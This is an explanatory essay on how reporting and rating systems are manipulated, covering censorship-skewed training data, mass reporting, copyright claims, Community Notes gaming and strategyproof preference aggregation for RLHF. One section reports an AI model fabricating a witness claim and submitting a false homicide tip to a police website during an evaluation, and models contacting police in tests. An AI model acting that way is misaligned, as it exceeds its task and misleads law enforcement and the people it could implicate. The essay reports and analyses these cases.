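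Under a repressive government, people also hide their own opinions. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* that this damages the AI systems such governments use for control. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, he found that a model became less accurate at identifying content to censor as censorship and repression increased. The loss of accuracy was larger during crises, when people said what they really thought. More data did not easily repair it, though material from freer countries helped.

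Suppose 300 of 1,000 residents oppose the government, but 270 of them write as if they supported it. A model trained on their posts would learn from data showing 30 opponents and 970 supporters. It may classify the view expressed in every post correctly and still miss nine out of ten opponents. If a crisis then leads the other 270 to speak openly, they may raise complaints that don't appear in the training data. Collecting another million posts from before the crisis would mostly add more praise.

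Censored writing can also affect models not built for surveillance. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) trained language-processing models on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two sets of models associated words such as "democracy" with noticeably different adjectives, and this difference carried over when the researchers used the models to classify the tone of news headlines. A developer who checked the encyclopedia's articles for false statements would not have found what its contributors had left out.

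### Tips written by machines

AI systems can also send reports. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* says that in safety tests, Anthropic's Claude models tried to contact the police when a user asked for something that might be illegal. In a later case, from July 2026, a model instead invented evidence about a real killing and sent it to a real police website.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. It wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering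 personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The department learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted it on 7 October. It called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

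Anthropic made the case public two days later. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, Anthropic said it was also changing the model's training.

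The model apparently filled in the form because filling in forms was a plausible example task. It had no grudge against anyone and, as far as the published accounts show, no reward to gain from a murder inquiry, so an investigator looking for a motive, as the Gestapo's officers did with jealous neighbours, would have found none. The model also claimed a vague memory and offered to say more, as a cautious, honest witness might.

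A person who wants to harm someone could ask a similar model to write fifty such tips in different styles, each signed with a different name. A police force that received them through a web form might have no way to tell that they shared an author.

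## What happens when user complaints drive content moderation?

Social media platforms receive far more complaints than any police force. Most complaints concern a post that a reviewer can read, which should make a false one easier to expose than a rumour about a neighbour. But the volume is so large that software makes many of the decisions, and a group that wants a post removed can send hundreds of complaints in an afternoon.

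Suppose a user flags a joke as harassment. The flag goes into a queue, where its priority may depend on the alleged offence, the size of the post's audience and the number of people who flagged it. Software may remove the post, dismiss the complaint or pass it to a human reviewer. If the platform removes the joke, its author can appeal. The platform may later use the final decision as a label when it trains software to handle new complaints. If the removal was a mistake and the author never appealed, the joke would be wrongly labelled as harassment in the training data.

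Appeals correct many mistakes. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, platforms have since reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. The error rate among all decisions is probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. But a platform that corrects its labels only after appeals will keep the mistakes that users didn't appeal.

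Ordinary users seem to flag fairly honestly. On Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, human inspectors checked abuse reports, and users faced no penalty for false ones. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found a high correlation between the number of reports a user filed and the number that inspectors upheld, and concluded that a reported post had very likely broken the rules. The correlation alone doesn't show this, since it would be perfect even if inspectors upheld exactly half of every user's reports.

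### Mass reporting

Mass reporting, in which many accounts coordinate complaints against one target, is a different problem. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam for mass reporting. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes six hostile networks, including this one. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* quotes Meta as saying that the network sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints to get activists' accounts suspended. Many of the complaints came from real accounts, so a check for fake accounts would have missed them. Five months earlier Meta had removed another Vietnamese group, E47, whose members reported posts they disliked, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld.

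In Bolivia, a network linked to the government and its party used fake accounts and mass reporting against opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where fans of celebrities also organised publicly to report posts that criticised their idols.

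These accounts show that people try mass reporting, but they don't show how many posts or user profiles were removed because of it. Whether it works depends partly on how the platform groups complaints. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 2% of complaints about harmless posts. If 100 people report the same harmless post and the platform treats their complaints as one case, the post has a 2% chance of removal. If 100 reviewers each judge it separately, and one mistake is enough to remove it, the chance is 87%.

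Merging the complaints solves this problem, but the group can instead report 100 different posts by the same activist. The chance of at least one wrongful removal is again 87%. If the platform suspends accounts after three violations, the activist has a 32% chance of being suspended, even though the reviewers are right 98% of the time.

A group that uses reports to target activists may not need false ones. Most people who post every day for years have broken some rule, so the group can search an activist's old posts and report the real violations it finds. A classifier trained on the resulting removals would be trained on far more examples of rule-breaking by activists than by their opponents, whose posts nobody searched.

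In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), some users suggested that platforms should check that each flag comes from a human and does not serve a political agenda. The first check would stop automated campaigns but not E47's members. The second would be hard to carry out and would discard true reports from people who dislike the poster's politics.

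### Copyright claims

Copyright complaints are the best-measured kind because YouTube publishes how many it receives and how disputes end. Most come from Content ID, software that compares uploaded videos with files supplied by rights holders and makes a claim when it finds a match. The rights holder can block the video or take its advertising revenue. In 2024 rights holders chose the revenue for more than 90% of claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

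When an uploader disputes a claim, the claimant reviews the dispute first. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request removal of the video. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires.

YouTube's Content ID produced 772 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group that criticises the system. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* reported that uploaders disputed 3.7 million of these claims and won 60% of the disputes. They defeated about 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total. In 2024 they won more than 65% of disputes. *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026) reports that uploaders won most disputes in 2025 too.

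YouTube cites the low dispute rate and critics cite the high success rate, but neither figure shows how many claims are wrong. Uploaders would defeat 0.3% of claims if 0.3% were wrong and every affected uploader disputed them, or if 3% were wrong and one in ten did. Uploaders can also win disputes over valid claims. TorrentFreak notes that uploaders typically win because the claimant releases the claim or misses the deadline, and a company may let a valid claim go if the video earns almost nothing.

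Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims people made by hand in 2024 and 0.54% of the automated ones. People may make more mistakes than the software or act in bad faith more often, but they may also handle harder cases, such as short clips in a review.

A rights holder can also send a formal takedown notice under a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership. If an uploader formally contests a notice, YouTube must restore the video unless the claimant sues. TorrentFreak says claimants sue in fewer than 1% of such cases.

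Some people make false copyright claims for money. In 2019 YouTube sued a man it accused of sending false notices against video-game channels and demanding payment to withdraw them. In 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with collecting millions of dollars in YouTube revenue by claiming music they did not own. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyses 135 videos in which creators complained about copyright enforcement, including false claims made with ulterior motives. The videos show what kinds of abuse creators believe they face, but not how common that abuse is, because creators with no complaint don't make such videos.

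Under section 512(f) of the Act, a person who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice must pay the damages it causes, including legal fees. However, a federal appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal* that a sender who sincerely believes the video infringes copyright is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. The sender must still consider whether the use is lawful. The reasonable-grounds test in EU whistleblower law is stricter. The penalty also applies to formal notices, not to Content ID claims, which made up 99% of copyright claims on YouTube in the first half of 2021.

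A test of what the sender believed is especially hard to apply when a program sends the notice. Google Search received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, or about 160 a second, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. One company, Link-Busters, sent 3.2 billion of them for book publishers. Many requests concerned pages that Google had never included in its search results. These errors probably come from careless automation. TorrentFreak thinks an algorithm on Google's side approves most requests unless something is clearly wrong.

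### The European rules on notices

The DSA is meant to make a reporter's record matter more than the number of complaints. Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Platforms must handle the organisation's notices of illegal content first, although they don't have to agree with them. The organisation must publish a yearly report on its notices, and the regulator can withdraw the trusted flagger status if too many are wrong.

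If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total these made up, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. Because the share counts, a volunteer who makes 20 mistakes in 2,000 notices is less likely to be suspended than someone who sends only 20 notices and gets them all wrong.

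Platforms must publish how often they suspend reporters, but there is little public evidence that the suspension rule has stopped a mass-reporting campaign. The rule is poorly suited to this because it applies to people who frequently send false notices, and a campaign can involve a thousand people who each send one. It also covers only notices of illegal content, and a group can often flag a post as spam or harassment under the platform's own rules instead. The Commission says 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions.

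People whose posts are removed may not find out that a reporting campaign was responsible. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 about possible breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Most were about poor explanations for moderation decisions or reporting systems that were hard to use.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes in one period, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. But one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms failed to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. An activist whose account was suspended because of a reporting campaign is therefore less likely to get a proper review than someone who lost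 a single post.

### Publishing only what opponents agree on

X, formerly Twitter, uses a different method for misleading posts. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write short notes correcting the posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

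The software counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. Its core model predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The first term is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is this rater's leniency. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software estimates this scale from past ratings, and it mostly matches left and right in politics. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the support for the note that leniency and shared views don't explain. X uses it as the note's score and normally requires a score above 0.40, along with other checks.

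The software searches for the values that best predict the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on $i_n$ as on $f_n$, so the model attributes support to shared views where possible. The table shows the formula's results for raters of average leniency at −0.5 (left) and +0.5 (right), with $\mu$ at 0.17.

| Who rates the note | Score |
|---|---|
| Only left-leaning raters, who all find it helpful | 0.35 |
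| Equal numbers from both sides, and only the left finds it helpful | 0.29 |
| Equal numbers from both sides, and everyone finds it helpful | 0.72 |

Another thousand left-leaning raters would not get the first note published, so a one-sided campaign fails even if nobody opposes it.

A group could instead try to fake agreement by giving some of its accounts a history of left-leaning ratings and others a history of right-leaning ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming Consensus*, using simulations with X's published data. Fewer than ten extra ratings per note could lift 7% to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, depending on how extreme the accounts' apparent views could be. The extra ratings could not lift any note that the model already scored as clearly unhelpful. The researchers estimated that ten ratings would cost about $30, mostly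 for phone plans to verify the accounts.

These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, and requires helpful ratings from both sides. After the study, X added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, a group trying to manipulate a note would need about 100 times as many accounts. Four of the study's researchers work on Community Notes, and no outside team appears to have tested the new check.

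Raters can block a note without hiding which side they are on, because a note fails if one side withholds its support. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's software on 20,000 simulated notes with 10,750 simulated raters. When about 20% of raters voted against every helpful note from one side, the software published none of that side's helpful notes and treated the other side's much as before. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% of raters voting this way could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

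To filter out bad raters, X removes people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this worked until there were enough bad raters to change the outcomes, after which their votes looked accurate. Five per cent of X's real raters would be more than 50,000 people. But most raters never see a given note, so a much smaller group could make up 5% or 20% of the people who rate notes on one subject.

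A few raters already have a large influence on Community Notes, with no known coordination. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the software without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of 152,565 published notes lost their helpful status. The most active raters were also the most politically one-sided. The notes that lost their status may still have been good, since removing honest ratings can also leave a good note without enough support.

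X rewards agreement as well. Since 2022, new contributors have had to rate notes in line with the eventual outcome before they can write their own. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may encourage them to vote for what they expect to win. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that a note is good, as with copied reports.

### Training on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed using contributors' ratings to train language models to write notes, much as RLHF trains chatbots. X opened Community Notes to AI writers that September but left the rating to people.

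The early results were good. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes written by an AI over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, although the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. X still published a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, against 18% of the human notes), partly because the AI could write only after users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and received fewer ratings.

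However, notes rated helpful are not necessarily true. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that raters were more likely to mark notes on hard-to-check claims as missing key points, but no more likely to call them incorrect. A model trained on such ratings could learn to avoid difficult subjects.

Asking raters for written advice has helped less than one might expect. In 2026 X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) found that revision raised the notes' scores, but only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A shortage of raters was one likely reason. About half the suggestions also contained nothing verifiable.

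X's own AI, the Community Writer, now produces most of the published notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. Past ratings influence almost every step of its work:

| Step | How the Community Writer uses ratings |
|---|---|
| Choosing posts | One model predicts which posts will get a published note, and the writer skips many of the others. |
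| Writing | X trained one of its two writing models on what people had found helpful. |
| Checking drafts | Another model compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. |
| Deleting notes | Another model withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. |

The process starts when users request notes on a post or ask questions such as whether it is true. The widest feed of these posts included 73% of the posts that later received a published human note. The AI never considered the other 27%, so people who ask for notes partly decide what it examines.

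This gives a coordinated group a way to affect posts it has never voted on. Suppose the group blocks accurate notes about one company. The model that chooses posts would learn that posts about this company rarely get a published note, and the blocked notes would join the recent failures used to reject new drafts. The AI writer would then propose fewer notes about the company, so honest raters would have fewer chances to correct the pattern. Miller and colleagues did not test for this, and no study has documented it. Human contributors could still write notes about the company, and they remain important, since 30% of posts with a published note in June had no AI proposal.

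## Can honest reporting be made the best strategy?

Five people are deciding how formal a chatbot should sound, and higher numbers mean more formality. They want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. If the developer uses the average of their reports and everyone reports honestly, the setting is 4.6, but the person who wants 9 can raise it to 9 by reporting 31. If the developer instead uses the median, the middle number when the reports are in order, the setting is 4 whether that person reports 9 or 31.

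When the median report determines the setting, nobody can gain by lying, provided each person wants the setting as close as possible to their own number. If the median is 4, someone who wants 9 changes nothing by reporting a higher number, and a report below 4 would pull the median further from 9. No group can make all its members better off with false reports either. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this back to a result by the economist Hervé Moulin.

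A developer who prefers the average could limit the scale to numbers from 0 to 10. But if everyone then reports whatever number brings the average closest to what they want, the people who want 2, 3 and 4 will report 0 and the other two will report 10. The average is 4, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report. That setting is reasonable, but the reports now look like those of a deeply divided group, and a model trained on them would learn very little about what the five people wanted.

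### Why ordinary training resembles a points vote

Raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers, so none of them can report 31. They can still exaggerate across several comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. For an answer $a$ among $m$ answers, the count is

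$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b P(a \text{ over } b),$$

where $P(a \text{ over } b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random.

Suppose three raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 80%. B's average is 70%. The two raters who prefer B can change the result by claiming that C is better than A, although they think C is the worst answer. A's average then drops to 60%, which leaves B with the highest score. The false votes are all in the comparisons between A and C, so a developer who checked only the comparisons between A and B would not find them.

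People who do this may have a good reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users lose one point of usefulness from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it adds 3.2 points on average, but 80% of users still prefer an answer without it. The researchers proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer is best on average, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the rater cares. The poorer pupils might therefore reasonably rank every rival answer last.

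Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters disagree or were judging different things. In one test on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, judging answers by the low end of the range cut the share of cases in which the reward model preferred the harmful answer from 25% to 13%. However, the method does not remove raters' reason to exaggerate.

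### One liar among many

Some methods estimate a separate scoring rule for each rater and then combine the rules, so that strong preferences count for more. They infer the strength of a preference from how consistently the rater chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who picks A over B 60% of the time seems to prefer A by 0.4 points, while someone who picks A 95% of the time seems to prefer it by 2.9. A rater can therefore exaggerate a preference just by picking the favored option more often than they otherwise would.

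Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two such methods and found that raters could gain by lying under either. In their simplest example, answers have two qualities, which we can call humour and detail. Answer A has half a point of each, and answer B has three-quarters of a point of humour and no detail. One rater values only humour and the other only detail. If both are honest, A is worth one point in total and B is worth 0.75, so the method chooses A and the first rater gets 0.5. But if the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, A's total falls to 0.5, so the method chooses B and the first rater gets 0.75.

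In the worst case, one liar can destroy almost all the value of the system. Suppose 100 raters each value answer A at one point, and another rater gains a hundredth of a point from answer B. If the method accepts claims of up to 101 points, that rater can make B win, and the other raters lose 100 points so that the liar can gain 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof uses a similar case, in which the liar claims to care about a feature that nobody values. The case is contrived, because each honest rater must care so little that one extreme claim outweighs them all. If the honest raters' preferences were as strong as the method allows, a lone liar would have little influence.

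### The price of ruling out lies

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s, shows why it is hard to make honest reporting the best strategy. If a voting rule always chooses one winner, at least three candidates can win, and no voter can ever gain by lying, then the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF by treating each possible answer as a candidate. Suppose nine of ten raters value answer B at one point and answer A at zero, while the tenth values A at one point and B at 0.99. If the tenth rater is the dictator, the method chooses A, which is worth one point in total, although B is worth 9.99. With $k$ raters, a fully strategyproof method can therefore achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total.

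Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't remove this limit. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite that is useless to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, which they like almost as much. Any dictator will pick their own favourite, worth one point in total, over a compromise worth nearly ten. These are worst cases, but if raters mostly agree, a dictator chosen at random will do almost as well as the best method.

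### A median for each feature

The median avoided this problem in the example of the five people because their wishes lay along a single line. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a method that extends it to models with many features:

1. The developer estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, such as humour or detail, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, the method takes the median of the raters' weights.
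3. Since the weights are uncertain, it considers every set of medians that the margins of error allow and chooses the model whose worst plausible score is highest.

If the developer knew the weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. In practice, estimation errors can push a median from just above zero to just below it, which gives raters some reason to misreport. With high probability, the most that rater $i$ can gain is

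$$c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of comparisons each rater makes. The guarantee can fail with probability $\delta$. The term $\kappa_i$ is larger if rater $i$'s comparisons leave some kinds of answer untested. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit. The paper doesn't give a value for the constant $c$, so we can't tell from the formula how tempting a lie would be in a real system.

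The method also requires that a rater's score be a weighted sum of known features and that each feature can be changed without affecting the others. The second condition is hard to meet, since a chatbot can't make its answers much shorter and also more complete. When that condition holds, the best model has as much as possible of every feature whose median weight across raters is positive and as little as possible of the rest, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

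A majority vote doesn't measure how much people care, so this method would also drop the information about Pell Grants. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their method approaches the best possible result as raters and comparisons are added, because the median weight approaches the average one. This is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average. But if 80% of raters have a weight of −1 and 20% have a weight of 20, the median of a large group will be −1 and the average 3.2, and adding more raters won't close the gap.

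### Is ordinary RLHF already strategyproof?

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They show that if raters always pick the answer they prefer, a model trained by ordinary RLHF has on average the same effect on people as a lottery that draws a rater for each question and gives the answer that rater would choose. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the lottery gives A 80% of the time. A false vote can only make the voter's preferred answer less likely, so honesty is the best strategy.

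This is consistent with the earlier example, where burying answer A worked for two raters because the model always gave the answer with the highest score. If the model instead chose between pairs of answers in proportion to the votes, their lie would sometimes get them C, the answer they liked least, when they could have had A.

Real training can fall anywhere between these cases, depending on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If two answers were equally likely at the start, a fully trained model picks the higher-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/\beta})$, where $g$ is the gap between their scores. An 80-to-20 vote produces a gap of 1.39, so the model gives the popular answer 80% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and almost every time when $\beta$ is 0.1. Developers who use a smaller $\beta$ therefore give raters more reason to vote strategically.

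The lottery can also lose nearly all the value that the best compromise would provide if a few people care a great deal and everyone else has a slight preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, dilemmas for self-driving cars and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, though, some of the 2,387 raters would have fared better if the model had picked answers at random.

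### Paying raters to agree

A developer can also try to pay raters for honest reports. Whistleblower rewards depend on a court that can tell true reports from false ones, but nobody can check a rater's report of which of two condolence letters is kinder. The developer can only compare that report with other people's.

The simplest scheme pays raters when they agree. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a 2004 computer game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Villagers in Giaveno were responding to a similar incentive when they repeated names the inquisitor already had.

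Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are faulty. A careful rater notices a problem in 60% of the faulty answers and mistakenly sees one in 10% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a rater who sees a problem should expect another careful rater to see one 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a rater who sees no problem. If the developer pays raters for agreeing, a rater who sees a problem does better by hiding it, since the other rater will report no problem 60% of the time.

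Peer prediction corrects this by treating each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. Reporting a problem counts as forecasting a 40% chance that the other rater reports one, and reporting none counts as forecasting a 15% chance. The developer then pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. If $f$ is the forecast and $x$ is 1 when the other rater reports a problem and 0 otherwise, the payment in dollars is $1-(x-f)^2$.

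| Rater's report | Pay if the other rater reports a problem | Pay if the other rater reports none | Average pay for someone who saw a problem | Average pay for someone who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 64 cents | 84 cents | 76 cents | 81 cents |
| No problem | 28 cents | 98 cents | 70 cents | 87 cents |

Raters earn six cents more by reporting honestly, whether or not they saw a problem. This works only if other raters are honest, the developer knows the figures of 40% and 15%, and the raters hold the same beliefs.

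If all the raters agree never to report a problem, each earns 98 cents without reading the answers, compared with an average of 85 cents for honest work. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game many times. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while workers on a fixed wage were more honest. False reporting was easy to settle on in this experiment because workers could learn from repeated rounds and already knew the right answer. A fixed wage might do worse if finding the truth took effort. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) finds that a group must reach a certain size before it can profit from agreeing to misreport.

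### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know how raters expect one another to answer. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Part of the score rewards an accurate prediction. The rest, called the information score, rewards an answer that is more common than raters predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose. It earns a high information score if raters predicted 25% on average and a low one if they predicted 75%.

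The information score for answer $k$ is $\log(\bar{x}_k/\bar{y}_k)$, where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of their predictions. It favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. In the chatbot example, raters who see a problem predict that 40% will report one, while the rest predict 15%. If the chatbot's answer is faulty, 60% of a large group will report a problem, which is more than either prediction.

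| Rater's report | Score if the answer is faulty | Score if it is sound | Average for someone who saw a problem | Average for someone who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| No problem | −0.54 | 0.09 | −0.29 | 0.03 |

Honest reporting again gives the higher average score in both cases, as long as the other raters are honest. But if everyone reports no problem and predicts that everyone else will too, each rater scores zero. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, honest raters also average zero, so a group that agrees on an answer scores just as well without doing the reading.

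The scheme also needs a large group with shared expectations. Lehmann cites survey data in which people's expectations differed widely. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to train language models, calls the need for a shared starting belief the biggest barrier to practical use. It gives a proof that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in their beliefs.

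There is little good evidence about how the truth serum works on real people, because most studies don't explain the scoring to participants. They only tell them that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but those who had to pay gave only 44%. People who were told that honesty would maximise their reward said they would donate 47%. But the promise may be false, because honesty pays best only if others are honest too. Professional raters might discover this by comparing their earnings.

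### Agreement about which answer is better

Paying for agreement may work better when raters compare two answers than when they judge one. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay each rater according to how many pairs of items that rater and another put in the same order. When raters judge a single answer, errors are rare, so a rater who finds one expects to be in the minority. But if two answers look equally promising beforehand, a rater who finds one of them better should expect most other raters to agree.

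Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is then a rater's best response when the other raters are honest, even if pay isn't proportional to the score. Many earlier schemes don't guarantee this. If only the top third of raters get a bonus, for example, a rater may prefer a lie that scores lower on average but has a better chance of a very high score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing scheme handled such payment rules without strong assumptions.

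The proof depends on raters having no reason to favour either answer in advance. If they know that most people pick the longer answer, they can earn more by picking it too. Raters could also agree to always choose the answer on the left. The developer can defeat that plan by shuffling the order for each rater, but raters can still see which answer is longer.

### Charging for influence

In auction-style schemes, participants instead pay for their effect on the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several proposals for RLHF extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their involvement causes the others.

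This would remove the incentive for the lie about humour and detail. The first rater could still get answer B by pretending to dislike detail, but would have to pay the half point that the second rater loses by not getting A. The first rater would then gain only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for being honest. Honest participants may have to pay as well. When both tell the truth and the method chooses A, the second rater owes 0.25 points, because the first rater gets 0.5 from A but would have got 0.75 from B if the second had not taken part.

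Such a system could suit companies that share a model and have money at stake. Hao and Duan cite a proposal by Soumalias and colleagues for online advertising, in which advertisers would compete to influence a model's answers. The system makes less sense for hired raters, who expect to be paid, or for the public, since wealthy people could buy more influence. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on annotation incentives typically assumes professional raters under contract and doesn't fit ordinary users.

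Collusion is a problem here too. If two raters each claim that B is worth ten points to them, B would still win if either one withdrew. Neither rater has changed the outcome alone, so neither pays anything.

### Earning influence over time

Hao and Duan reward accurate reports with influence instead of money. They consider a navigation app whose users report how likely a road is to be congested. The app uses the reports to train a language model, and road sensors later reveal the truth. Users whose reports were accurate get more weight in the next round.

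The details of the scoring matter. Suppose the app gives a user a weight of 1 if their report was within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion can expect a weight of 0.3 by saying so, but 0.6 by claiming to be at least 80% sure. Hao and Duan's rule instead multiplies a user's weight by

$$1 - \alpha (r-t)^2,$$

where $r$ is the report, $t$ is 1 if there was congestion and 0 if there wasn't, and $\alpha$ sets how harshly the app punishes errors. If the user's real belief is $p$, the expected squared error is $(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second part doesn't depend on the report, so the user does best by reporting exactly $p$.

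Hao and Duan proved that the app's predictions eventually become about as accurate as those of its best user. The median doesn't achieve this because it never gives the most accurate person full credit. Giving more weight to users who agree with the majority also fails because people can side with the majority without knowing anything.

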